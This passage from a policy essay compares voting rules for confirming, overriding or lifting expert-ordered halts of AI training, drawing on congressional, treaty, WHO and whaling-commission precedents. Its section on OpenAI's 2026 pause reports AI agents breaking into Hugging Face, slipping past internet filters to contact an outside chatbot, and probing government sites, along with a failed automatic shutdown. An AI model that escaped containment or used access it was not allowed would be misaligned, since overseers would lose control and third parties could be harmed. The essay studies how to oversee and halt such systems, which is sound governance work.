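Despite the dispute, the Senate voted 51 to 46 on 3 December 2026 to revoke EPA's permission for a California rule on pollution from ships in port (roll call in Incumbent, *H.J. Res. 210*, 2026). The House had already agreed, and the decision now rests with the president (Stone, *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships*, 2026).

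The ban on "substantially the same" rules would be especially risky for AI. If Congress voted down a halt because the tests were weak, and better tests six months later showed that the experts had been right, the agency might need a new law before it could order a second halt. An AI law could avoid this by letting an override cancel only the finding in question, so that the agency could issue another finding based on new evidence.

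### Requiring a yes vote for major rules

Some members of Congress want to reverse the CRA's default. The proposed REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny) would stop any major rule from taking effect unless both chambers approved it within 70 days of session and the president signed the resolution. The House passed versions in 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2023, but the Senate passed none of them.

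Supporters of requiring both chambers to approve a rule argue that rules with large costs amount to laws, so elected politicians should have to approve them publicly. Opponents answer that either chamber could block a rule by doing nothing, without defending its reasons. That would give each chamber back much of the power it lost in *Chadha*. The requirement would be constitutional, because an unapproved rule would only be a proposal.

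The bill's emergency exception would let the president put a major rule into effect for a single 90-day period if there was an imminent threat to health or safety, or if national security required it. An AI halt might qualify, but the president would have to be willing to use the exception.

### Closing military bases from a list

Congress has used an override most successfully when closing military bases. Closing a base eliminates local jobs, so members try to keep the bases in their own districts open. A 1977 law gave them so many ways to delay closures that the Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade.

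In 1988 Congress turned to an independent commission to decide which military bases to close. Under the procedure Congress adopted in 1990, the defence secretary proposes a list of closures using published criteria. The commission holds hearings, visits bases and can add bases to the list or remove them. The president must then accept or reject the whole list, and may send it back once. If the president accepts it, Congress has 45 days to reject the whole list by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If Congress does nothing, the closures become binding.

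Commissions produced base-closure lists in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, and all five took effect. The first four closed 97 major bases. Members of Congress whose districts lost a base forced votes on the lists but never came close to winning. The House voted 381 to 43 against rejecting the first list in 1989, and 324 to 85 against rejecting the last in 2005.

The all-or-nothing vote explains much of this record. A member could not save one base by trading favours with colleagues, because nobody could amend the list. Most members had no threatened base in their district and so had little reason to reject the list. The commissioners also acted as a check on the Pentagon. In 2005 they rejected its proposals to close the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, and the Portsmouth shipyard in Maine.

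A list can still be a bad one even if every vote to reject it fails. GAO later found that the 2005 round cost about $35 billion to carry out instead of the planned $21 billion, and that its expected savings over twenty years had fallen by almost three quarters. Members of Congress could not easily correct individual mistakes because they could reject only the whole list.

Bundling would suit a general limit on AI better than a finding about one model. If a single finding covered every training run above a threshold, a government could not exempt its own company without also exempting that company's rivals. But frontier AI has only a few developers, in even fewer countries, so any bundled finding would be sure to affect both the United States and China. Most members of Congress, by contrast, could vote for base closures knowing that the closures would happen elsewhere.

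### The snail darter and the God Squad

A legislature that has promised to respect a finding can still pass a law exempting one project. Congress did so for the Tellico Dam in Tennessee. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was building the dam when a biologist discovered a small fish called the snail darter in the river in 1973. The government listed the fish as endangered in 1975.

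The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to take actions that would jeopardise a listed species. In June 1978 the Supreme Court held that this ban applied even to a nearly complete dam that had cost more than $100 million. Congress responded that November by creating the Endangered Species Committee, which soon became known as the "God Squad" because it could decide whether a species lived or died.

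The committee consists of six senior federal officials and a representative of each affected state. It votes on whether to exempt a project after government biologists have found that the project threatens a species. Members must consider whether there is a reasonable alternative and whether the project's benefits outweigh those of the alternatives. At least five members must vote for an exemption, and the project remains blocked if fewer do.

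In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist and a member of the committee, pointed out that even though the dam was 95% complete, finishing it would cost more than it was worth. The experts and the political officials agreed that economic grounds alone justified stopping the dam.

In June 1979 a Tennessee congressman who supported the dam added an exemption for Tellico to a large spending bill, and the House adopted it in less than a minute, without debate. The Senate first rejected the exemption and then accepted it by 48 votes to 44. President Carter reluctantly signed the bill in September, and the reservoir began to fill in November, ten months after the committee's refusal.

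The fish survived. Biologists had moved some to other rivers and later found more populations, and the government removed it from the endangered list in 2022. In 2025 a study led by the Yale biologist Thomas Near concluded that it was not a separate species. The finding that stopped the dam may therefore have been wrong, but Congress did not know any of this when it overrode the finding in 1979, so it deserves no credit for correcting the error.

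The committee granted only two exemptions in its first 47 years. The first, in 1979, was for the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming. The second, in 1992, allowed logging in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived, but the government withdrew it after a lawsuit.

On 31 March 2026 the committee met again and exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had argued that environmental lawsuits threatened energy supplies while the United States was at war with Iran (Brown, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*, 2026). The committee voted unanimously in a meeting that lasted about fifteen minutes (The Lens, *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico*, 2026).

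The vote was short because the law left the members little to decide. The committee must grant an exemption if the defence secretary finds it necessary for national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) notes that nobody had used this clause before. In 2025, government biologists had found that without precautions the drilling could endanger the survival of Rice's whale, of which about 51 remained. They had also proposed precautions, which oil companies were following. The exemption covers existing leases and new ones until 2029. Several groups have sued, and it is unclear whether the committee still had to follow its full procedure after the secretary's finding.

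National security is the argument an AI company and its government would be most likely to use against a halt. A national security exemption would let a single minister cancel the panel's finding, however many votes an ordinary override required. If governments insist on such an exemption, they could limit it to a named training run, give it an expiry date and require a second official to approve it. A legislature could still pass a new law, but an exemption hidden in a spending bill might attract more attention if the panel had already published its reasons.

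### Two rules for sending inspectors

Two arms control treaties set opposite defaults for almost the same decision, which is whether to carry out a short-notice inspection of one member's territory at another member's request. Under both the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, an elected council of states can vote on the request.

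Under the chemical weapons treaty, a "challenge inspection" goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* explains that this takes three quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, within 12 hours of receiving the request. The council may stop the inspection only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Its discussions may not delay the inspectors, who can arrive as little as 12 hours after the accused state hears of the request and stay at the site for up to 84 hours.

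Under the test ban treaty, an inspection needs approval from at least 30 of the council's 51 members within 96 hours of the request. The inspectors must arrive within six days of the request, so the staff start preparing before the vote and stop if it fails.

The two voting rules differ most in how they treat states that would rather not take sides. An accused government can stop a challenge inspection only if 31 council members vote against it within 12 hours, but it can stop a test ban inspection if 22 of 51 members vote no, abstain or stay away.

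Under the test ban treaty, an inspection needs the council's approval to start but not to continue. Inspectors must report on their progress within 25 days of that approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all the council's members (26 of 51) votes within 72 hours to end it. Drilling for radioactive evidence, the most intrusive step, requires another vote of approval. An AI agreement could also mix defaults, for example by requiring a vote to start a halt and then letting it continue unless members vote to end it, or by requiring approval only for the most costly measures.

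Neither rule has had a real test. The test ban treaty is not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia. Its staff have only practised inspections, in Kazakhstan in 2008 and in Jordan in 2014. No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.

Governments have had reasons to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites that they linked to Syria's weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead. But a government that requests one has to accuse another state openly, may have to reveal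 intelligence, looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and invites a request against itself.

Both treaties require a government to request the procedure, so an easy vote is useless if no government wants to do so. An AI panel that could test models and publish findings on its own initiative would avoid this problem, and its members would not have to fear a counter-accusation against their own country.

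### How the United States disabled the WTO's appeals body

Findings are hardest to vote down at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the earlier trade agreement, dispute panels' reports needed consensus to take effect, so the losing government could block them. Since 1995 the WTO has used negative consensus, under which a report takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. Because the government that won the case would have to agree too, adoption is practically automatic.

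Members accepted this partly because the losing side could appeal. The Appellate Body had seven judges, who served four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each case. Its rulings also took effect by negative consensus within 30 days. But members appointed the judges by ordinary consensus, so any one government could block an appointment.

The United States complained that the judges exceeded their powers, missed their deadlines and treated their own earlier rulings as binding precedent. It blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge in 2016, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every new appointment. As the judges' terms ran out, the Appellate Body shrank until, after 10 December 2019, it had only one judge and could not hear new appeals. Howse points out in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration did not reverse the policy.

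This also weakened the first stage. A panel's report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a body with no judges remains pending indefinitely. A losing government can again block a ruling against itself, which negative consensus was supposed to prevent. The United States did this on 24 February 2026 with a ruling on clean energy tax credits, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026). At the same meeting it blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal by 130 members to fill the vacancies. By 23 June it had done so 98 times.

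The American position has been consistent. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative maintained that members had still not addressed its "fundamental concerns". The European Union and some other members have set up a substitute appeals procedure among themselves, but it does not bind the United States.

### Where the opposition goes

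The American campaign suggests that letting findings stand unless they are voted down protects each finding but gives opponents a reason to attack the institution instead. When a government could block individual reports, it had little need to fight over who wrote them. Once it lost that power, fighting over appointments became the easiest way left to resist. But the WTO is only one case, and the voting rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the Trump administration was also hostile to many international bodies with much weaker powers.

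The base-closure commissions had similar trouble with appointments. In 2005 Senator Trent Lott of Mississippi, who opposed further closures, held up the nomination of the commission's chair. President George W. Bush bypassed him by appointing the commissioners while the Senate was in recess. Members of Congress could not remove individual bases from a commission's list, but they could prevent a list by refusing to authorize a commission. The Pentagon asked for new rounds repeatedly from 2012 onwards, and Congress refused.

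Opponents can also use budgets to obstruct findings. In April 1995 Congress barred the Fish and Wildlife Service from spending money on adding species to the endangered list. The ban lasted about a year, and Congress did not have to dispute the evidence for any species. In late 2019 the United States held up the WTO's budget until other members agreed to cut the Appellate Body's funds.

For an AI panel, the remedy is to give decisions about its members and budget a safe default too. Members could stay in office until their successors arrive, governments could appoint replacements by majority vote, and the budget could stay at the previous year's level if governments didn't agree on a new one. The draft agreement between the United States and China does not go this far, since either country could block a Director-General's second term. But a government that could not defeat a finding, change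 the panel or cut its budget might leave the agreement, so some influence over appointments may be worth tolerating.

### The same AI halt under each rule

Suppose the company in the nine-state example is American and has 42 days of training left. Four states support the halt, three oppose it and two abstain. An American law allows a federal agency to enforce the panel's finding, subject to Congress. In the House, 230 members oppose the halt and 205 support it. In the Senate, 52 oppose it and 48 support it. The president supports the halt.

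The table applies the American rules to Congress and the international rules to the nine states, with the same voting shares rounded up to whole states.

| Rule | What the vote requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-house veto (before 1983) | A majority of either chamber to cancel the halt | The House cancels it |
| Congressional Review Act | Both chambers and the president, or two thirds of each chamber, to cancel it | The finding survives, but if it counts as a major rule, training ends during the 60-day wait unless the president waives it |
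| REINS Act | Both chambers and the president to approve it | The halt fails, unless the president uses the 90-day exception |
| Base-closure procedure | Both chambers and the president, or two thirds of each chamber, to reject it within 45 days | The finding survives, but training ends three days before it becomes binding |
| Endangered Species Committee | Five votes for an exemption, or a national security finding by the defence secretary | The halt stands unless the committee exempts the run |
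| Chemical weapons inspection rule | Seven of nine states to stop the halt within 12 hours | The halt stands |
| Test ban inspection rule | Six of nine states to approve the halt within 96 hours | The halt fails |
| WTO negative consensus | All nine states to reject it | The halt stands, but one state can block the panel's next appointment |

Several of the American cases depend on the president's position. If the president opposed the halt, the same majorities in Congress could cancel it under the CRA or the base-closure procedure. But a president who controlled the agency could tell it not to order a halt, and there would be no override vote. An American override rule would therefore protect the experts only if they could make their finding without the president's permission.

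In two of the cases, the finding survives the vote, but the training run ends before the waiting period does, as it would with an eight-week objection period. For an override to work on AI, the halt would have to start immediately, and politicians would have to vote while it was in force.

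## Emergency halts that lapse unless politicians confirm them

Under a provisional halt, the experts' finding stops training at once. The political body then receives notice and a deadline to confirm the halt or let it lapse. In the nine-state example, a thirty-day halt that ministers did not confirm would delay the end of training from day 42 to day 72. Ministers would still have had a month to examine the evidence while the model was unfinished.

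The drafters of such a rule must decide who may start a halt, how long it lasts, whether the experts may start a second halt when the first one lapses, and what the company may do during a halt. A short deadline limits the damage from a false alarm, but politicians may not have time to check the finding or even to meet. A company that can keep improving its training methods during a halt loses little, as Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's postponed run suggests.

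### Two deadlines in British law

Part 2 of Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* contains a rule of this kind. The monarch normally makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting might cause serious damage. An event must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, though the event need not have happened yet. The regulations must also be urgent, necessary and proportionate. They can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including banning an activity, so they could probably stop a dangerous training run.

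Ministers must present the regulations to Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse at the end of seven days, counting the day of presentation, unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they last no more than thirty days, counting the day they were made. If a minister made regulations on 1 March and presented them on 3 March, they would end on 9 March without approval and on 30 March with it. If Parliament is not due back within five days of the regulations being made, it must return within that time. The two Houses can also amend or cancel the regulations at any point.

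Under the Act, a minister makes the finding and a larger group of politicians checks it. In an AI version, the panel would make the finding. During debate on the bill, the Conservative MP Patrick Mercer proposed an even earlier check by a small cross-party committee of senior parliamentarians (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 26*, 2004). Parliament did not adopt the idea, but a standing committee of that size could meet within hours, which a council of ministers from nine countries probably could not.

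No British government appears to have used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. A UK parliamentary committee noted that ministers had chosen not to use the Act for their pandemic laws, and wrote that emergency powers "are lent, not granted". For lockdowns, ministers relied on an older public health law that gives Parliament 28 days, not counting long recesses, to approve urgent rules. England's first lockdown began on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons did not vote on it until 4 May, 39 days later.

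Parliament also passed a new Coronavirus Act. The original bill would have let its powers last two years, which Sinclair contrasted with the frequent renewals the 2004 Act would have required. Jeff King, a law professor, defended the new law in evidence to Parliament, saying that monthly renewal of some of its powers would have been "even more untenable". He had a point, since everyone expected the pandemic to last much longer than a month. But this means a strict deadline protects the legislature only if the government has no easier law to use instead.

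The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar gap. The technical body can pause a single run or a whole "class of training runs" without an expiry date. A Director-General who doubted that both governments would confirm a lower emergency threshold could therefore try to pause every run above that threshold as a "class", and the pause would last unless one of the governments vetoed it.

### Emergency declarations at the World Health Organization

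Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) alone decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". Governments have no vote on the declaration. The Director-General must consider the advice of a committee of outside experts but does not have to follow it.

This power does not guarantee a fast decision. When the committee first discussed the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members disagreed, and several thought it was too early to declare an emergency. They complained that they could only answer yes or no, and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, could have declared an emergency anyway, but he waited until the committee supported one on 30 January. During that week, the number of confirmed cases rose from under 600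 to more than 7,800, partly because laboratories were catching up on tests.

Tedros acted differently in 2022, when mpox (then called monkeypox) was spreading in countries where it had been rare. In June the committee voted 11 to 3 against declaring an emergency. Over the next month, according to Fortune (2022), the number of countries and territories with cases rose from 47 to 75, and the worldwide case count went from more than 3,000 to over 16,000. When the committee met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. (Fortune reverses these two figures.) The official report (WHO, 2022) states only that the members "did not reach a consensus". Tedros declared an emergency two days later, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's backing, according to the World Economic Forum's *Monkeypox* (2022).

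When a more dangerous strain spread in 2024, the committee met on 14 August and Tedros declared an emergency the same day. Under the same rule, the decision therefore took anywhere from less than a day to a month, depending on the evidence and on one official's willingness to act.

Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them, as the United States had that July. The Director-General still decides after hearing the committee, but can now also declare a "pandemic emergency" if a disease is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. This new level is above the existing one, so it does not provide the earlier, milder warning that the committee wanted in January 2020.

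A WHO emergency continues until the Director-General ends it, though the recommendations issued with it lapse after three months unless renewed. The recommendations do not bind governments, which is probably why governments let an unelected official issue them without a vote. An order to stop training would bind a company and cost it money from the first day, so governments would be much less likely to leave the whole decision to one person.

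### Stopping a run and deciding to stop it

A rule OpenAI adopted in 2026 shows how quickly a developer can stop its own models. In July, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI adopted the rule to deal with suspicious behaviour during training or testing. Monitoring tools had to alert staff within thirty minutes, and staff then had another thirty minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they could not, they had to pause the run immediately.

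On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within fifteen minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have followed but failed, and that the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

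In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, puts the decision a few hours after the company disclosed other incidents on 25 September, so some runs may have continued for several days after the first one stopped.

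The company has since described a central system for stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts output if the system itself breaks down. The remaining delay occurs because the computers have to recheck stored permissions, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

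Cutting off output stops reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. The 35-second figure may not apply to the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from existing text and produces no output to cut off. Stopping that stage should not take long either, because a developer can shut down the job running on its chips.

Even so, deciding takes far longer than stopping:

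| Case | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's central system, November 2026 | Order to stop | Model output ends | Up to 35 seconds |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | Staff acknowledge the alert | Staff stop the run by hand | 2.5 hours |
| OpenAI's wider pause | First run stops | Reported decision to pause the others | About 5 days |
| UK emergency regulations | Presentation to Parliament | Deadline for both Houses to approve | 7 days |
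| WHO, Covid-19 | Committee's first meeting | Declaration | 8 days |
| WHO, mpox in 2022 | Committee's first meeting | Declaration | 30 days |
| England's first lockdown | Lockdown begins | Vote in the House of Commons | 39 days |

Letting the experts order the halt before politicians vote would therefore add much more to an AI agreement than a faster switch would. The agreement would also have to give someone outside the company a way to check that the run had stopped, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it.

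The September pause also suggests that a halt can achieve its purpose before any vote. OpenAI needed only eleven days to close the gap in its network and test the repair, so a thirty-day halt for the same reason could have lapsed harmlessly. But if the finding were that a model can build its own successor, the developer would be unlikely to make the model safe in a month, and the halt would be useful only if politicians extended it.

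### Thirty days and two vetoes

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, both the United States and China would have to agree to extend an emergency limit beyond thirty days. Condon reported that, days after OpenAI's agent reached the internet, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". If the draft had been in force under that policy, any emergency limit would have lapsed on its thirtieth day, whatever the evidence.

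A limit could also lapse even if both governments wanted to keep it. Three American surveillance powers expired in March 2020. Both chambers of Congress voted to renew them, but they passed different versions, and neither became law. The United States and China could similarly agree to lower a threshold but disagree about how far.

Slowness alone could have the same result. Suppose each of the two governments has a 70% chance of finishing its review within thirty days, and an 80% chance of approving the new limit if it does. Each then has a 56% chance of approving in time. If they decide independently, the chance that both approve in time is 31%.

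One remedy is to make the first extension easier to approve than a permanent change. If either government could extend the limit once, for another thirty days, the limit would have an 81% chance of surviving the first deadline under the same assumptions. Both governments would still have to approve it by day 60. Because each government could hold up the other's companies for an extra month on its own, both might insist that the technical body support the extension too.

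The Director-General might instead try to issue the same limit again on day 31. The draft neither allows nor forbids this. If it is allowed, a Director-General could keep a limit in force for years without either government's approval, unless one of them established that its veto covers emergency changes. If it is forbidden, a company only has to wait thirty days for an unconfirmed limit to lapse.

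British law has the same weakness. Ministers may make new emergency regulations when the old ones lapse, and the 2004 Act sets no limit on how often. A proposal to end any series of regulations after 90 days, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2004), did not become law. A fixed cap would prevent endless renewal, but it would also end a halt that was still necessary. Renewals can be legitimate. WHO reissued its mpox recommendations three times before the second emergency ended in September 2025, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. An AI agreement could allow a repeated halt only if the experts published new evidence, such as results from a test they had not run the first time.

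The Director-General might also hesitate to start a halt. A limit that lapsed after a month would have cost companies money, angered at least one government and made the next warning easier to dismiss. Because either government could veto the halt, it would seem worthwhile only if the Director-General expected both to agree. The Director-General would then be most likely to start halts that both governments already wanted, for which the emergency power would only save time.

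OpenAI's August rule offers a way around this hesitation. It required staff to stop the run unless they could clear the alert, so nobody had to volunteer to start a pause. An AI agreement could similarly specify a test result that halts a run automatically and give the panel a few days to show that the result was wrong. The halt could begin with the single run that failed the test and spread to similar runs only if the panel confirmed the danger. A false alarm would then disrupt fewer runs, and the Director-General would have less reason to wait.

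## Lifting a halt when experts say it is safe

To end a halt that has continued past its first deadline, the experts who found the model dangerous must find that training can safely resume, and in most designs politicians must vote again. A voting rule that makes a halt hard to start can also make it hard to end if the halt continues until politicians vote to lift it.

### One voting rule, two defaults

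Suppose the nine states need six votes for any decision, and six of them voted to stop training. Two years later the panel finds that developers have solved the problem. Five ministers accept the finding and want to lift the halt, but the other four do not trust it.

If the halt continues until the council ends it, training stays stopped, because the five ministers are one vote short. If the halt expires after two years unless the council renews it, training resumes, because only four ministers want a renewal.

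Under the first default, six states must agree to start a halt, but only four are needed to keep it going. Under the second, six must agree to keep it going, so four can end it even if the panel reports that the danger has not decreased. If the council needed seven votes, three states could prolong a halt under the first default or end one under the second.

### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) has kept a halt in force for forty years under a rule of the first kind. Governments created the commission under a 1946 treaty meant to conserve whales "and thus make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018), the IWC sets binding catch limits in an annex called the Schedule, on the advice of a Scientific Committee. Changes to the Schedule need three quarters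 of the votes, not counting abstentions, while non-binding resolutions need a simple majority.

At first this rule protected the whalers. In 1980 a ban on hunting sperm whales failed although 14 countries supported it and only 6 opposed it. Canada was the only non-whaling country to vote against the ban, which would have passed with its support, according to NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt*.

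On 23 July 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) adopted a moratorium on all commercial whaling by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, one vote more than the three-quarters majority it needed (EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*). The IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule* set catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". The IWC promised to keep the moratorium under review using "the best scientific advice", to assess its effects by 1990, and to consider other limits. But the moratorium had no expiry date, so lifting it would also take a three-quarters majority.

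A background note in the International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) gives two main reasons for the moratorium. Scientists lacked the information to set safe limits, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The Scientific Committee could help only with the lack of information. It spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating safe catches. The method would allow no hunting of a population below 54% of its original size, and would set quotas that let populations grow to more than 70%.

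The committee backed the method unanimously, but the IWC declined to adopt it in Kyoto in May 1993. The committee's chair, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned. He told The Independent that the reasons were "nothing to do with science" (*Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*). In his resignation letter, he asked what the point of a scientific committee was if governments treated its unanimous recommendations "with contempt".

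The IWC accepted the method a year later. But in the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), governments decided not to use it until the Schedule contained a complete management scheme, including inspections. They then argued about how many international observers to send, how to track whaling ships, whether to keep a DNA register of the whales killed, and who would pay. In 2007 they acknowledged an impasse.

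| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Share in favour | Share needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Ban on hunting sperm whales | 14 | 6 | 70% | 75% | Failed |
| 1982 | Moratorium on commercial whaling | 25 | 7 | 78% | 75% | Passed |
| 2006 | Resolution against the moratorium | 33 | 32 | 51% | Majority | Passed |
| 2018 | Quotas for indigenous hunters | 58 | 7 | 89% | 75% | Passed |
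| 2018 | South Atlantic whale sanctuary | 39 | 25 | 61% | 75% | Failed |
| 2018 | Resolution for the moratorium | 40 | 27 | 60% | Majority | Passed |
| 2018 | Japan's plan to allow some commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 40% | 75% | Failed |

Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* reports that the 2006 resolution called the moratorium "no longer necessary". Lifting it would have taken 49 of the 65 votes. If a simple majority had been enough, and governments had voted the same way on a binding decision, commercial whaling could have resumed that year.

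By 2018 the whaling countries no longer had even a majority in the IWC. Japan proposed setting catch limits for species that the Scientific Committee considered healthy, and allowing a simple majority to make future changes to the Schedule. After Japan lost the vote, its vice-minister for fisheries announced a "fundamental reassessment" of its membership. Japan left the IWC on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

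Other countries had already found ways around the moratorium. Norway used the objection procedure described earlier. Iceland left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with an objection to the moratorium. Japan, before it left, had hunted whales under scientific research permits, although the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the aims of its Antarctic programme did not justify the number of whales it killed.

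The moratorium is still in force. At the IWC's meeting in Hobart, which ended on 2 October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a resolution that could have led to renewed commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that the resolution was withdrawn on the last day. The proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary failed again at the same meeting, so the three-quarters rule continues to block new protection for whales as well as new hunting.

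### Did the politicians ignore the science?

The text of the moratorium supports Hammond's complaint. Governments had promised to reconsider it in light of scientific advice, and the treaty's stated purpose included a whaling industry. They first declined to adopt the advice, then made its use depend on a scheme they never completed. At the 2018 meeting, Iceland called the opposition to commercial hunting "whale exceptionalism" because other animals were not treated the same way.

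A few days after Hammond's resignation became public, Peter Taylor, a member of a group of independent scientists, disputed this view in a letter to The Independent. In *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, he argued that adopting the method would have been just as political as rejecting it. He added that outside scientists could hardly follow the method, and that it might reduce minke whales, the one species still abundant, to unacceptable levels. Hammond's team might have found the right answer, he wrote, but "the question was wrong in the first place".

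Evidence that a species is plentiful cannot change some governments' opposition to whaling. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* states that Britain opposes all whaling except limited hunting by indigenous peoples. A 2018 resolution supporting the moratorium also gave the IWC the task of restoring whales to their pre-industrial numbers, a much higher standard than the 54% at which the scientists' method would have allowed hunting.

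Governments were entitled to make this choice, since no method for calculating safe catches can establish whether killing whales for profit is acceptable. The inspections were also a real concern. Hammond himself accepted that before lifting the moratorium, the IWC had to settle how to monitor catches and whether hunters could kill whales humanely. But Japan had a legitimate grievance, because some governments had promised a scientific review when no scientific result would have changed their vote.

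An AI agreement could avoid such a dispute by specifying in advance what happens if the expert panel finds that lifting a halt is safe. If governments want to be able to keep a halt for other reasons, such as unemployment, they should write those reasons into the agreement. Otherwise the panel might spend years on a question whose answer would not affect the decision.

### A default that depends on the experts

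In 2018 the IWC also changed how quotas are renewed for indigenous hunters in Alaska, Greenland, Russia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Previously, quotas covered a few years at a time, and each renewal needed three quarters of the votes. Now they renew automatically for six years if the Scientific Committee advises that the hunt will not harm the whale stocks and that circumstances have not changed significantly. Chile and several other Latin American countries objected to automatic renewal.

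A similar rule could end an AI halt once the panel found that training was safe, unless six of the nine states voted to keep the halt. In the example above, training would resume, because only four ministers distrusted the finding. The rule would protect developers from governments that kept changing the conditions for resuming, but it would also make a false finding of safety much harder to stop. Governments that fear such an error more than a needless halt should require a vote to resume training.

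### Conditions for relaxing limits on AI

In a workshop paper from July 2026, Finke asks when states should loosen an agreement that caps the computation used for AI training. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed it and would raise the cap in steps. He looks for precedents in past treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them set out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit rules concern a single state that wants to leave early.

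Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning that a condition tracks the real risk even when companies try to satisfy it without becoming safer or opponents try to keep it from being met. The second is preserving sovereignty, since states that feel trapped may break the agreement. The third is verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell whether the condition holds. The last is precedent, or success in earlier treaties.

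| When the limit loosens | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, under the agreement's own terms | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| After a fixed time | Low | Medium | High | High |
| When a state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| After a period without AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| When states create a joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
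| When safety research and society are prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Under conditions that states agree on later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Only preparedness scores high on accuracy. A period without incidents is easier to verify, but models built under the limit might cause no harm even if larger ones would. Someone could also deliberately cause incidents to prolong the halt.

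Somebody has to judge whether the world is prepared before states raise the limit. Finke considers requiring states to get approval from a council of experts, but he expects governments to resist this because they might weigh the risks differently. The council could instead answer narrower questions that governments had chosen, such as whether researchers had proved an upper bound on the chance that a model produces harmful output, or whether they could fully explain the outputs of a model above a certain level of capability.

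Even a narrow test can mislead. Finke describes a defence against misuse that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A council that had relied on the first result would have raised the limit too early.

Finke recommends a five-year limit because nobody can yet specify good conditions for relaxing it. During that time, a new organization would propose these conditions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The states would have to agree to them. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

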